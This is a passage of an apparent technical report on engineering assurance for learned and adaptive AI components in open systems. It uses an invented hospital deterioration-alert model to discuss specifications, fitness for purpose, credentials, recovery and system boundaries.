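# Designing organisations and assurance for adaptive AI components in open socio-technical systems

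## Learned components in open systems: terms and background

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Examples include image classifiers, speech recognisers and language models. Some learned components, called adaptive components, change after approval because the supplier retrains or updates them, or because they store memories of earlier work or keep learning in service.

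Engineers have long gained confidence in a system by writing down what it should do, fixing where it begins and ends, testing it, and approving it until somebody changes it. This routine suits a lift or a payroll program better than it suits a learned component, particularly one that works among people and machines that no single organisation controls. Engineers disagree about how large the difference is and whether the problem is new.

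### A hospital buys a warning model

An invented example helps to define the terms. A hospital buys a model that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. The supplier trained it on old records from other hospitals. Every fifteen minutes, the model calculates a risk score for each patient from the pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level and latest laboratory results in the electronic record. If the score passes a threshold, the nurse on duty receives an alert on a handset, looks at the patient and decides whether to call a doctor. The hospital starts by using the model on three wards: surgery, general medicine and care of older people. The supplier runs the model on its own servers and may install new versions under the contract. The hospital buys its record system from a different company.

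The model is a component, but it is less obvious what else belongs to the system. In *INSYTE*, a scheme for classifying AI systems, Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025) define a system as a set of interconnected components that work as a unit to achieve a specific purpose. If the purpose is to get help to a sick patient in time, the system has to include the record, the network, the handset, the nurse and the doctor, because a risk score can't treat the patient by itself. A socio-technical system consists of people, organisations, rules and machines that together produce a result. The supplier's engineers might well define the system more narrowly and include only what produces the score. One of the people who tried out the scheme asked whether the user is part of the system in clinical decision support. Porter and colleagues reply that applying the scheme takes judgement, including about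 where the boundary lies.

The system's environment is everything outside its boundary that can affect it. The hospital's environment includes the flu season, the supply of agency nurses and the release schedule of the company that supplies its patient-record software.

A system is closed when its designers know and control everything that crosses its boundary. No real system is fully closed, though a lift controller comes close. An open system exchanges information, people or materials with things its designers don't control and can't fully list. The hospital's system is open in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the record company can change the format of the blood-pressure field. Doctors who receive alerts may also start treatment earlier, which then appears in the records from which the supplier trains the next version. Boxer argues in *The ‘wickedness’ of socio-technical ecosystems*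 that nobody can simply draw a boundary around such systems and analyse what is inside, but that society depends on them too much to leave them unanalysed.

The terms verification and validation come from older engineering practice. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, defines verification as checking against a specification and validation as checking against the end user's need. At the hospital, verification might mean checking whether an alert reaches the handset within a minute, while validation would mean checking whether nurses now get to deteriorating patients sooner. A model can pass verification and fail validation, for instance by raising so many alerts that nurses stop looking at them.

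Assurance means building a justified case that a system deserves trust. An assurance case consists of claims about the system, evidence for them and an argument that connects the two. It gives confidence but no guarantee. The evidence can come from how developers built the product or from tests of the product itself. Dstl wants some of it to be unfavourable, because an assessor who finds nothing wrong has probably not looked hard enough.

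In a traditional project, engineers break a broad intention down into precise low-level requirements, test those, and reason back up to the behaviour of the whole system. Learned components disrupt the first step. The one-minute rule for alerts breaks down neatly into limits on network delay and processing time, but "recognise a patient who is getting worse" doesn't break down so neatly. Training data, with its examples of deterioration in past patients, partly takes the place of the requirement, and engineers can't point to the part of the model that implements a given clinical rule. The individual pieces of evidence may be sound, but, as Dstl puts it, they don't join together as well as they would for a traditional system.

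### From buildings to cities

The phrase "socio-technical ecosystem" comes from a study of military software. The US Army asked the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, how to build systems with billions of lines of code. After twelve months, Feiler, Gabriel and colleagues (2006) replied in *Ultra-Large-Scale Systems* that such systems would also have huge numbers of users, owners and interconnections, and that the usual methods would fail as a result.

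The paper's main comparison is between a building and a city. One organisation can specify and construct a building, but many people build parts of a city for their own reasons, with no specification for the whole. They work within zoning laws and building codes and rely on shared streets, water and power. People repair and demolish parts of the city every day while it keeps working. According to the paper, building a city requires skill in constructing buildings, but that skill does not help much in designing the city. Similarly, engineers designed the internet's protocols, but nobody designed the Web as a whole.

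An ecosystem, in their usage, is a community of interdependent and competing people, computing devices and organisations in a changing environment. They admit that the analogy with biology is imperfect. They then list seven characteristics, each of which undercuts something that software engineers normally take for granted:

- Control is decentralised. No central body can settle every conflict, and two parts of the system may settle the same conflict differently.
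- Requirements conflict, and nobody knows them properly until the system is in use. Each attempted solution changes people's view of the problem.
- The system evolves continuously while it runs, without a tidy cycle of building, using and rebuilding.
- Its elements are mixed, inconsistent and changing. Configuration records are never fully accurate, and a replacement part that looks equivalent sometimes isn't.
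- People are elements of the system as well as users of it, so their collective behaviour affects what it does.
- Failures are normal. A file transfer that fails once in a million uses will fail about once a day if people use it a million times a day.
- Buying the system and operating it happen at the same time, and no prime contractor answers for the whole.

A very large system needs permanent arrangements for handling faults that a smaller one could treat as accidents. Similarly, a city needs a fire service, even though fires in any single building are too rare to justify its own fire engine.

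Feiler and colleagues were forecasting systems that did not yet exist, and they expected all seven to appear together only at a scale far beyond that of any hospital. Several still appear in the hospital because different organisations own its parts, which has little to do with size. Most of the assumptions in the table below come from the 2006 account of ordinary software practice, and the right-hand column continues the invented example.

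| | What a closed, static design assumes | What happens in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The buyer can state the requirements in advance, and trade-offs between them stay stable. | The surgical ward wants early warnings and accepts false alarms. The ward for older people, short of staff at night, wants fewer alerts. Both use the same model. |
| Scope | The design covers the machine, and people are merely its users. | An alert helps only if a nurse acts on it. The record company and the laboratory can alter the model's inputs without asking anyone. |
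| Predictability | Engineers know the configuration and can foresee the effect of a change well enough. | The supplier installs a new version in the same month as the wards receive new blood-pressure monitors. Nobody can list in advance which patients' scores will move. |
| Assurance | Test results hold until the next planned change. | Changes arrive from several organisations on no common schedule. The test results describe last spring's model and last spring's patients. |

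### Eight dimensions in place of one scale

The term "learned component" covers systems from programs that sort photographs to ones that book medical scans. Industries have usually ranked such systems on a single scale of autonomy, according to how little a human operator has to do. Porter and colleagues object that a single number leaves out too much and that the levels do not match between industries. For example, a Level 3 car has a human ready to take control, but a Level 3 ship in one maritime scheme does not. INSYTE scores a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions and plots the result on a radar chart, which allows 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, profiles.

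The table compares two systems. CLARA 4, one of the scheme's worked examples, is a clinical telephone assistant. Its agents, each running on a large language model, talk to patients and use software tools to order tests, book scans, make appointments and prescribe medicine. The other system is a frozen image classifier, whose parameters do not change after training. It labels chest X-rays as showing a collapsed lung or not, and a radiologist checks every result. Porter and colleagues do not profile such a classifier. Its scores here are based on their level descriptions, and another assessor could set some of them a level higher or lower.

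| Dimension | What it measures | Frozen classifier | CLARA 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | How far the system works without explicit instructions | 3 | 4 |
| Adaptiveness | How well it copes with uncertainty and change in operation | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth of functionality | The range of its task or output types | 0 | 4 |
| Depth of functionality | The number and complexity of steps in a task | 0 | 5 |
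| Environmental diversity | The variety of things around it and of their interactions | 1 | 4 |
| Environmental dynamism | The frequency, speed and size of changes around it | 1 | 3 |
| Independence from intervention | How far it works without human action | 1 | 5 |
| Independence from oversight | How far it works without human monitoring | 0 | 1 |

The two systems differ by only one level on underspecification. Even the modest classifier learned its task from labelled pictures, so verification against written rules is already difficult for systems far simpler than anything people would call an agent. The agent, CLARA 4, adds nearly all the other difficulties. Clinicians must check it regularly, yet its tasks score 5 for depth, and Porter and colleagues warn that even expert users are unlikely to be able to verify deep tasks in real time.

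The scores need careful interpretation. CLARA 4 receives the top mark for independence from intervention, which is defined as no human intervention, yet a clinician signs off its downstream tasks where regulation requires it. For a tool that only informs a human decision, as the classifier does, the scheme's table gives Level 1 but its text gives Level 2. Sixteen people evaluated INSYTE in two rounds, and fifteen saw a use for it in their work. They reported how easy and useful they found it, but this does not show whether two teams would give the same system the same profile.

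Adaptiveness in INSYTE chiefly means coping with surprises during operation. An agent with fixed parameters can score highly by replanning when a scan slot disappears, whereas replacing a model overnight does not in itself make it more adaptive in this sense. Learning in service enters only towards the top of the scale, and the CLARA example counts more frequent product releases under environmental dynamism. A component that can change after approval, which this report calls adaptive, may therefore score low on adaptiveness, and INSYTE has no separate axis for such change.

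### The dispute over how new this is

Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, an essay against the idea that AI makes software engineering obsolete, think the novelty of learned components is overrated. They find an established counterpart for each property that worries people. Trained models are opaque, but in practice so are most conventional components, which teams use without good documentation and often without access to the code. Learned components can be nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can give different outputs, but any system with physical parts is nondeterministic too, and any system that includes people receives unpredictable inputs. Retraining changes behaviour without notice, and third-party cloud services do the same. Many useful conventional systems also never had a precise specification, and their users judge them by fitness for purpose. Engineers have also spent decades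 building dependable systems from unreliable parts, using redundancy, firewalls and runtime checks.

Before the hospital bought the model, it already used a record system whose code nobody on the staff had read and monitors that drifted out of calibration, and it received software updates from outside.

Accidents in conventional software also support this side. In 1993 Lufthansa Flight 2904 overran a runway, killing two people and injuring 56. Kang and Shaw attribute the accident partly to the software's assumption that the wheels of an aircraft on the ground turn above a certain speed. The runway was wet, and the wheels aquaplaned instead of turning that fast. They also cite a National Academies study that attributed only 3 per cent of software accidents to bugs, and the rest to poorly understood requirements and usability problems. If wrong assumptions about the world have always caused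 most software accidents, then the methods for finding those assumptions are still the right place to start, whether or not a component is learned.

They concede that a language model may give vastly different responses to the same input, and that a retrained version may lose abilities the old one had. They say builders will therefore need interfaces that state their assumptions, limits on what the model may do, and checks on its output, but they deny that the principles have changed. A sceptic can reply that the parallels are weaker than they seem, because a worn bearing varies within limits that an engineer can measure, while comparable limits for a language model's answers are much harder to state.

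The 2006 report makes a different argument, which does not depend on any special property of learned components. Its premise is that beyond certain thresholds of complexity, central engineering is no longer adequate and cannot be the main way to create a system. This affects the remedies in Kang and Shaw's list, because installing a runtime check requires the authority to do so, and judging whether redundancy is worthwhile requires knowing which parts fail together. In a city-like system, no one has that authority or knowledge for the whole. That leaves regulation in a broad sense, meaning rules, incentives and shared services that keep local decisions from wrecking the larger system.

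Feiler and colleagues could cite the Web, which grew without a chief engineer and works, although they admit that its designers paid little attention to security and that later uses such as online shopping exposed the weakness. They could also cite the poor record of centrally controlled projects. In a 2003 survey by the Standish Group, a research firm, only 34 per cent of software projects counted as successes, up from 16 per cent in 1994. Their case is weakest on the point at which central control stops working, since a hospital with a handful of suppliers may still have somebody who can refuse an update.

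The two views overlap. Mary Shaw, co-author of the 2024 essay, was on the study team for the 2006 report, and both texts use city building codes as a model. Kang and Shaw use the codes to show how people can judge work acceptable without proving it correct, which gives engineers who are still in charge one more tool. In the 2006 report, the codes are part of what keeps a city working when nobody is in charge. For the hospital, the views differ on whether one safety officer, given enough checks and good contracts, can still answer for the warning system as a whole. Kang and Shaw's view implies that the officer can, with more work than before. If the 2006 report is right, past some point no officer could, and the hospital would do better to settle the rules under which the nurses, the supplier and the record company each answer for a part.

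## Design goals: specification and fitness for purpose

### The world and the machine

The hospital's warning model depends on the people and equipment around it to get help to a patient. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives a precise account of this dependence. He separates the machine, meaning the computer and its program, from the environment, meaning the part of the world where people feel the machine's effects. A design then needs three statements:

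- The requirement, R, describes what the customer wants to be true in the environment.
- The environment assertion, E, describes what is true there whatever the machine does.
- The specification, S, describes what the machine must do where it meets the environment. It may mention only events and states that the two share, such as a sensor reading or a motor switching on.

Jackson writes the relation between them as E, S ⊢ R. Anyone who knows E and S can deduce R without knowing anything else about the environment.

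One of his examples is a lift that has to stop level with a floor. A sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor switches on therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear lets the car rise 11 inches instead, it stops 2.75 inches too high and somebody trips. The program still meets its specification, and the fault is that E has become false.

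In the hospital, S might require an alert to reach the handset within a minute of the score passing the threshold. E then has to include the assumptions that the recorded blood pressure is accurate, that a nurse carries the handset and goes to check on the patient, and that a doctor is free. Jackson points out that E must describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, which is hard to predict when the machine changes people's habits. Nurses who come to rely on alerts may check less often on patients who haven't triggered one.

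The 1993 Warsaw overrun of Lufthansa Flight 2904 is an example of a failed environment assertion. According to the official account, the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft, would deploy only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears had compressed. This took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The spoilers, wing panels that help slow the aircraft, would deploy under the same condition or if wheel speed was above 72 knots on both sides. The designers had in effect assumed that an aircraft on the runway presses down hard on both legs or spins its wheels fast. Kang and Shaw blame an assumption about wheel speed, but in the official account wheel speed was a condition only for the spoilers, not the thrust reversers.

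The crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes and approached about 20 knots faster than usual, as their manual advised. They also had a strong tailwind. The right gear touched down first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, with the aircraft banked against the crosswind. At that speed the wings still carried much of the weight, and the left shock absorber did not compress enough until nine seconds and 755 metres later. The spoilers and reversers started to work only then, and the wheel brakes about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. The commission also criticises the crew for overlooking the tailwind on their display and trying to brake when they could have climbed away, so the assumption was only part of the cause.

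Investigators could at least read the condition that had failed, because somebody had written it down.

### Why a learned component rarely has a complete specification

Developers usually train a model because they can't write down the behaviour they want. Kang and Shaw say that developers who could specify it precisely wouldn't need the model. But a network that learns to imitate a slow physics simulation has a complete specification, which is the simulation itself. The hospital's model has a partial one. Anyone can state the range of its scores and how quickly it must calculate them, but no rule covers its main task of recognising a patient who is getting worse.

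The training data that replace such a rule need labels, so the supplier must choose something in the old records to count as "getting worse", perhaps transfer to intensive care. Jackson would want a rule for reliably recognising each basic term in the environment. He gives the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 as a case where the lack of one did harm. A control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open, because the indicator measured the current to the valve's electromagnet, not the valve's position. Transfer to intensive care has a similar weakness as a label. It shows that a doctor noticed the patient and found a bed, so a patient whom everyone overlooked may enter the training data as someone who was fine.

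The records also leave out much of what staff know. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) calls such records "digital shadows" because they contain only the part of a situation that somebody captured digitally. A nurse may worry about a patient's colour or unusual silence and never type it in. More records of the same kind won't supply that knowledge. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019) use the term "semantic gap" for cases where the normal conditions for completely specifying the intended function are missing. At the hospital, the gap is between what the doctors mean by deterioration and what the supplier could express in labels and test scores.

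Fixing the data and the test does not fully determine how a model will behave. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples kept back from training). The term has a narrower meaning here than in INSYTE. They found that such models could behave very differently in the conditions where people would use them, including in medical imaging and risk prediction from patient records. For the hospital, two versions with the same test score may therefore warn about different patients, and the score gives no reason to prefer either.

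That work is six years old and predates today's language models, which let a developer state a purpose in ordinary words. Shaw argues that going straight from such a request to running code skips the essential step of checking that the machine's specification faithfully expresses what people want. Her example is an older accident at a chemical reactor. The computer was required to leave all "controlled variables" as they were after a fault. The engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean settings such as the position of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the valve had opened, the program left it open, and the reactor overheated. If a developer gave a language model the same requirement, the resulting code could follow either reading.

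Conventional software is still not fully specified, and the reactor program had no learned component. However, Shaw now distinguishes between kinds of nondeterminism more sharply than the 2024 essay did. She writes that the statistical basis of language models differs in kind from variation due to physical parts or changing inputs, and that software engineers have not yet learned to manage the difference.

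### Fitness for purpose

Without a complete specification, engineers need another standard for accepting a system. Kang and Shaw propose fitness for purpose, meaning that the system is good enough for a given use in a given context. Formal proof remains one way to show this where the stakes justify the effort.

They place applications on a grid, with the consequences of failure on one axis and the degree of human oversight on the other. Users can tolerate the error rates of generative AI when the consequences are minor and people watch closely, but developers should use formal specifications and proof when the consequences are serious and nobody is watching. The table shows where three possible uses of the hospital's model fall on the grid.

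| Use | Consequence of failure | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Managers read a monthly summary of scores when they plan staffing. | Low, since they can correct a poor plan the next month | High, since they also look at admissions and staff sickness |
| A nurse receives an alert and examines the patient, and routine rounds continue. | High | High for false alarms, lower for missed patients |
| Software lengthens the gap between night-time checks for patients with low scores. | High | Low |

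The middle row doesn't fit neatly into one cell. A nurse who responds to a false alarm sees at once that the patient is well. When the model misses a patient, it sends no alert, so the only oversight is the next routine round. An assessor therefore has to place false alarms and missed patients separately, because "a nurse checks every alert" doesn't cover the patients the model misses.

The last row poses a bigger problem because the grid requires a formal specification where a learned component is least likely to have one. The hospital could refuse that use, or it could wrap the model in ordinary software that enforces a minimum frequency of checks whatever the score. Kang and Shaw accept the general point, since they expect generative AI to have a limited role in safety-critical functions until proper safeguards exist.

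Shaw's 2026 version of the grid includes a warning about mission creep, in which successful products take on new duties. Users should demand more confidence as automation and the consequences of failure increase. The hospital could move from the first row of the table to the last without changing the model. The original test results would stay the same, but the hospital would be relying on them for a use that nobody had in mind when the supplier ran the tests.

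Kang and Shaw also think being good enough for a task is too weak a standard when the task itself may be wrong. A model that faithfully reproduces past human decisions will reproduce any discrimination in them. They therefore add trustworthiness, using a list of components from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes safety, security, privacy and fairness. To apply the list, the hospital has to check for problems that a single accuracy figure would hide, such as whether the model misses more patients in one ethnic group than in another. But Kang and Shaw also make trustworthiness depend partly on users' perceptions, which makes it awkward as a test for acceptance, because nurses can trust a poor model with a clear display or distrust a good one because the last one was bad.

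### Credentials

Shaw proposes replacing the conventional specification, which is supposed to be complete and fixed, with a credential, which can be incomplete and can change as people learn more. A credential is a set of records, each containing an attribute, its value, the value's credibility and its provenance (where the value came from). Her example for the delay in a computer system includes a required limit of 10 milliseconds, a benchmark of 8 ± 2, field observations of 9 ± 5 with low credibility, and a human judgement that some interactions look risky.

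A credential for the hospital's model might contain these entries, with invented figures.

| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before an alert arrives | At most 60 seconds | Not applicable | Requirement |
| Delay before an alert arrives | 12 seconds on average | High | Supplier's benchmark |
| Delay before an alert arrives | 20 to 95 seconds | Medium | Two weeks of ward logs |
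| Emergency transfers flagged two hours ahead | At least 80% | Not applicable | Requirement |
| Emergency transfers flagged two hours ahead | 84% | Medium | Test on other hospitals' records |
| Emergency transfers flagged two hours ahead | Misses quiet patients at night | Low | Night nurses' judgement |

A reader can see that the benchmark results meet the limit on delay but the ward logs don't. The nurses' remark is also included, although nobody has quantified it yet. A bare specification would contain only the two requirements.

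The format doesn't specify how to combine entries that disagree. Shaw suggests methods from systematic reviews, which combine studies of varying quality, but she offers no worked procedure. She also wants a "field guide" comparing assurance techniques by cost, coverage and the confidence they give, so that a team could work out how much confidence it can get for its budget. She presents both the guide and the method for selecting techniques as open problems. The records have no separate field for the date or the model version. The provenance field would need to hold both, because an 84 per cent result for last year's version may be weak evidence about this year's.

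### Whether fitness for purpose can excuse anything

A supplier whose product misses a third of deteriorating patients can still call it fit for purpose by describing the purpose as "supporting clinical judgement". Critics of fitness for purpose can object that this lets suppliers lower the standard for "good enough" to match whatever the product does, while anyone can check whether a product has failed its specification.

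Shaw's nearest reply is that giving up on formal correctness creates a duty. Developers must decide, for each application, how much confidence each important property requires. This helps only if they decide before they see the results and write the decision in a form that can prove them wrong. For the hospital, that means three kinds of statement, again with invented figures:

- **Acceptance criteria.** On each ward, the model must flag at least 80 per cent of emergency transfers two hours ahead, with no more than four false alarms per nurse per shift. The criteria apply only within the stated operating domain, for example to adults on the three wards.
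- **Prohibited outcomes.** The system must never display a low score when the latest blood pressure is missing, and must never cancel a routine check.
- **Recovery requirements.** If scores stop arriving, the ward must know within five minutes and return to scoring patients by hand. The hospital must be able to restore the previous version within an hour.

One advantage of the prohibited outcomes is that they are easier to specify and verify. Jackson says that engineers must be able to reduce a proper specification to instructions that, when a condition holds, either cause an event within a given time or prevent it. The machine must be able to evaluate the condition from what it has already sensed. "Do not display a score when the blood pressure is missing" passes this test, so a programmer can implement it in ordinary code outside the model and verify it with the usual methods. "Flag patients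 who will need intensive care" fails because the condition lies in the future. For that requirement, the hospital can only estimate how often the model succeeds and must limit its claims to what tests can support.

The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A hospital under pressure to buy can set its threshold as low as 60 per cent, and emergency transfers are still an imperfect measure of the deterioration that doctors care about. Conventional correctness has the same weakness, because a specification can also be lax. But written criteria make the laxity visible, because an outsider can ask why the hospital chose 60 per cent, which isn't possible with a goal as vague as "supports clinical judgement".

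### Stakeholders who want different things

Setting the threshold also means choosing between people. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the design of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The example is simple because Jackson and Zave let one customer determine the requirements. Nobody may enter without paying, and the machine must not keep out anyone who has paid. They note that a wider requirement, such as one about the zoo's profits, might have led the developers to recommend selling the land. They limit the scope by listing exactly which events the requirement is about, such as a coin going into the slot or a visitor pushing the barrier.

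A hospital has no single customer of this kind. Suppose that 50 patients deteriorate in a month. With a low threshold, the model flags 45 of them and raises 900 false alarms. With a higher threshold, it flags 35 and raises 200. The lower threshold therefore catches ten more patients, with 70 extra false alarms for each. Staff on the surgical ward may find that acceptable, while staff on the ward for older people may not. Better measurement would make the figures more reliable, but the wards could still disagree about which threshold to use.

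Different thresholds for the two wards would settle this dispute, but not a dispute over what the problem is. Shaw retells a case about malnutrition in Cali, Colombia, from Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think. Experts from eight disciplines offered eight solutions. Nutritionists looked for the best affordable diet, but the region didn't grow enough food. Agronomists tried to grow more, but some children stayed malnourished because of intestinal parasites. Economists blamed poverty and designed training programmes. Each group had defined the problem in terms of its own field. In the hospital, a data scientist may see late rescue as a prediction problem, while a senior nurse sees too few nurses at night. If the nurse is right, a more accurate model will mostly produce earlier alerts that nobody is free to answer.

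Shaw and Kang both draw on Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two planning theorists who called such problems "wicked" in 1973 because the problems have competing objectives and no clear criterion of success. Some of the people affected may also be unwilling to say what they think, which limits what a consultation can achieve. The hospital can still record each group's criterion separately, with its source, and report results against all of them. A single combined score would hide that one ward's improvement had made another ward worse. Even with this record, who gives way depends on who has the authority to settle conflicting goals inside the organisation.

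### Designing for recovery

Kang and Shaw's rule of thumb is that developers should prevent failures with serious consequences but can fix minor ones afterwards. The rule works best when developers can list the possible failures in advance. They can't list them all for a learned component, so a high-consequence use needs a way to recover from failures as well as good prevention.

Recovery can take much longer than diagnosis. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals, banks and airlines. As Shaw recounts, engineers found the flaw within hours and sent out a fix, but staff had to restart many machines by hand, and the disruption lasted days. A requirement that covered only the time to find and correct a fault would have missed most of the damage.

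David Woods, who studies resilience in complex systems, uses the term "graceful extensibility" for a system's capacity to stretch when events go beyond what its designers planned for. Its opposite is brittleness, a sudden collapse at the edge of the planned range. He argues that every team or machine has a limited capacity to adapt, and that it fails when demands use up that capacity faster than help arrives from its neighbours. A night nurse with four alerts at once has reached that limit, and her patients' safety then depends on whether she can call a colleague from another ward without first finding a manager to approve it.

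People also have to know that they need to recover. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw reported that the bounce of the right landing gear on Flight 2904 gave the crew the false impression that both gears were down. They kept trying to brake during the seconds when they could still have climbed away. A hospital display that keeps showing the last score after the model has stopped would mislead nurses in much the same way.

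The system may also weaken the skills needed for recovery. Shaw visited a chemical plant that had just moved its operators into a central control room. The move gave the company less control than it expected, because experienced operators used to notice trouble as they walked around, from a change in a sound or a whiff of oil. Nurses who wait for the handset could similarly lose the habit of noticing trouble themselves.

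Graceful extensibility is harder to turn into a requirement than a response time, because no test can cover surprises that nobody has thought of. The hospital can still test some of the conditions for it. It could switch the alerts off on one ward for a planned shift, with extra staff standing by, and measure how long the nurses take to notice, whether they can still score patients by hand, and how quickly help comes from elsewhere. The drill would probably be hardest to arrange on the ward for older people, which is short of staff at night.

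## System boundaries

Switching off the alerts for a shift would test the nurses, the handsets and the help from other wards as well as the model. Whether all of these belong to "the system" depends on why somebody is drawing the line. People use the word "boundary" for at least four different lines:

- The software boundary encloses the code, the trained model and the settings that make up the product.
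- The control boundary encloses what an organisation can change, or can stop others from changing.
- The system boundary, in the strict sense that matters for assurance, separates what the assurance case covers from what it only makes assumptions about.
- The accountability boundary encloses the outcomes that an organisation has to explain and put right.

In a closed system, these boundaries are nearly the same. The firm that makes a lift writes the controller's program, chooses the motor and sensors, tests them together and is accountable if the car stops short of the floor. In the hospital, the boundaries differ. The table shows them from the hospital's point of view, and the supplier would fill it in differently.

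| | Part of the warning software? | Under the hospital's control? | Covered by the assurance case? | Does the hospital answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Yes | No, the supplier can replace it | Yes, for the version that the hospital tested | Yes, because it chose to use the model |
| Alert threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Handsets and ward network | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
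| Format of the blood-pressure field | No | No, the record company decides | No, the case assumes that it stays the same | Yes, if a wrong score harms a patient |
| Nurses' response to alerts | No | Partly, through training and staffing | Yes, on the three wards | Yes |
| Bed office's use of the scores to plan transfers | No | Yes, once managers find out about it | No | Yes |
| The same model at other hospitals | Yes | No | No | No, the supplier and those hospitals do |

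Only the alert threshold gets a plain yes in every column. The assurance case covers a model that the hospital doesn't control, so its evidence can lapse even if the hospital changes nothing. The blood-pressure field and the bed office are more dangerous because the hospital is responsible for the results but has no evidence about them. The supplier's control is also limited. Kang and Shaw describe programmers as working within layers of company and public policy, so a privacy law may determine which records the supplier can use for training.

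### Entanglement

Shared data can tie two products together even when no code connects them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes the problem and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns from all its inputs together, so if the distribution of one input changes and engineers retrain the model, the weight it gives to every other input may change too. The same can happen when they add or remove an input or alter a training setting.

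The slogan overstates the problem. Many changes make no practical difference, although engineers often can't tell in advance which ones are harmless. When a frozen model's inputs change, its weights stay the same, but its scores still change.

Sculley and colleagues discuss the case of an input that has always been wrong. Suppose the hospital's monitors read 8 points too high, and the supplier has tuned the model on a year of those readings. The model has learned to treat a recorded blood pressure of 98 as worrying, because the patient's true pressure is 90. A technician then corrects the monitors. Patients whose true pressure is 98 are now recorded at 98, and the model scores them as it used to score patients at 90, so the improved data causes a burst of false alarms.

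Other systems can also depend on the model. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that take a model's output as input without its owners knowing. The hospital's bed office could become one if it starts reading the scores from a log file to decide which patients to move. If the supplier later changes the scale of the scores, the office could move the wrong patients, and nobody who approved the change would have known that the office used the scores. Two systems can also affect each other through the outside world, with no data link between them. The 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues gives the example of stock-market models at two investment companies, where a bug in one model can change how the other bids and buys.

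Compilers can trace how one piece of code depends on another, but in 2015 far fewer tools could do this for data. Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting who can read a model's output, and using a frozen copy of an unstable input until someone has checked the new version. A frozen copy goes stale, so freezing could work for a table of drug codes but not for a patient's blood pressure. They draw on experience and don't estimate how often untraced dependencies cause harm.

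### Agents that choose their own inputs

Testers can at least list the inputs to the hospital's present model. An agent, a model that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and using software tools, selects some of its inputs while it runs. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) drew 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind these practices. Two of them are that testers can specify the inputs in advance and that the set of connected tools and services stays fixed. They argue that agents weaken both assumptions.

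The supplier might replace the warning model with an agent that can search a patient's notes, read letters from other hospitals and request a blood test. Testers could still decide which tools the agent has, but they couldn't know in advance which letters it would open or what those letters would contain. Checking a letter's format doesn't show that it is safe for the agent to read, because a language model may treat retrieved text as an instruction.

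Test results also become harder to explain. In one of the military scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the situation around a group of ships and decides which sensors to use. If the agent switches sensors when testers simulate worse weather, the testers can't easily separate the effect of the weather from the effect of the switch.

The set of connections can also grow, since several agent frameworks let developers add tools and agents later. Richard and colleagues imagine a multinational operation in which one country's system joins a shared coordinating agent. Technically, this adds only one connection, but it makes the certified list of parts out of date. That list also described the boundary that had determined what each nation was responsible for.

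These scenarios are invented, and Richard and colleagues inferred most of the difficulties from the properties of agents and test methods rather than from experiments. They also suggest a partial remedy, restricting the agent's capabilities and recording every change to them. Since the hospital can't list the inputs, it could define the boundary by the agent's permissions. Ordinary access controls can enforce a claim such as "The agent may read this patient's record and nothing else", but they don't determine how the agent will interpret the record.

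### What a narrow boundary leaves out

A nurse who answers a software alert is part of the system that rescues the patient, as well as a user of the software. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes the framing trap, in which designers promise a result for a whole system after modelling only part of it and leaving out such people. One example is a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. Its developers might guarantee that, at certain thresholds, the treatment of different racial groups will differ by no more than a given percentage. But judges make the decisions, and they don't follow the scores consistently. If a judge departs from the scores more often for one group, the guarantee may not hold for the judge's decisions.

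The hospital could fall into the same trap. Suppose the model flags 80 per cent of deteriorating patients, whatever language they speak. A test of the model alone would find no difference between language groups. But suppose nurses act promptly on 90 per cent of alerts for patients who can describe their symptoms in English and on 60 per cent for those who can't. Prompt help then reaches 72 per cent of the English speakers and 48 per cent of the others.

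Selbst and colleagues describe four more traps:

- In the portability trap, designers assume that a tool will work the same way in a new setting. Light bulbs and generators developed in France failed in West Africa, partly because the engineers had not considered how villages might share generators or pay for electricity.
- In the ripple effect trap, they overlook how a tool changes the people around it. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing power struggle over who could run them and interpret the results.
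- In the formalism trap, they replace a contested idea with a formula. Fairness can depend on procedure as well as outcome, since an employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, while the same dismissal for another reason may be legal.
- In the solutionism trap, they start with the technology and work outwards, so they never ask whether to build it. The hospital might save more patients by hiring another night nurse.

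The traps are a diagnosis supported by examples and earlier sociological studies. An assessor can use them to decide what to ask about a boundary, but not to measure how much harm a particular omission will cause.

### Writing the boundary down

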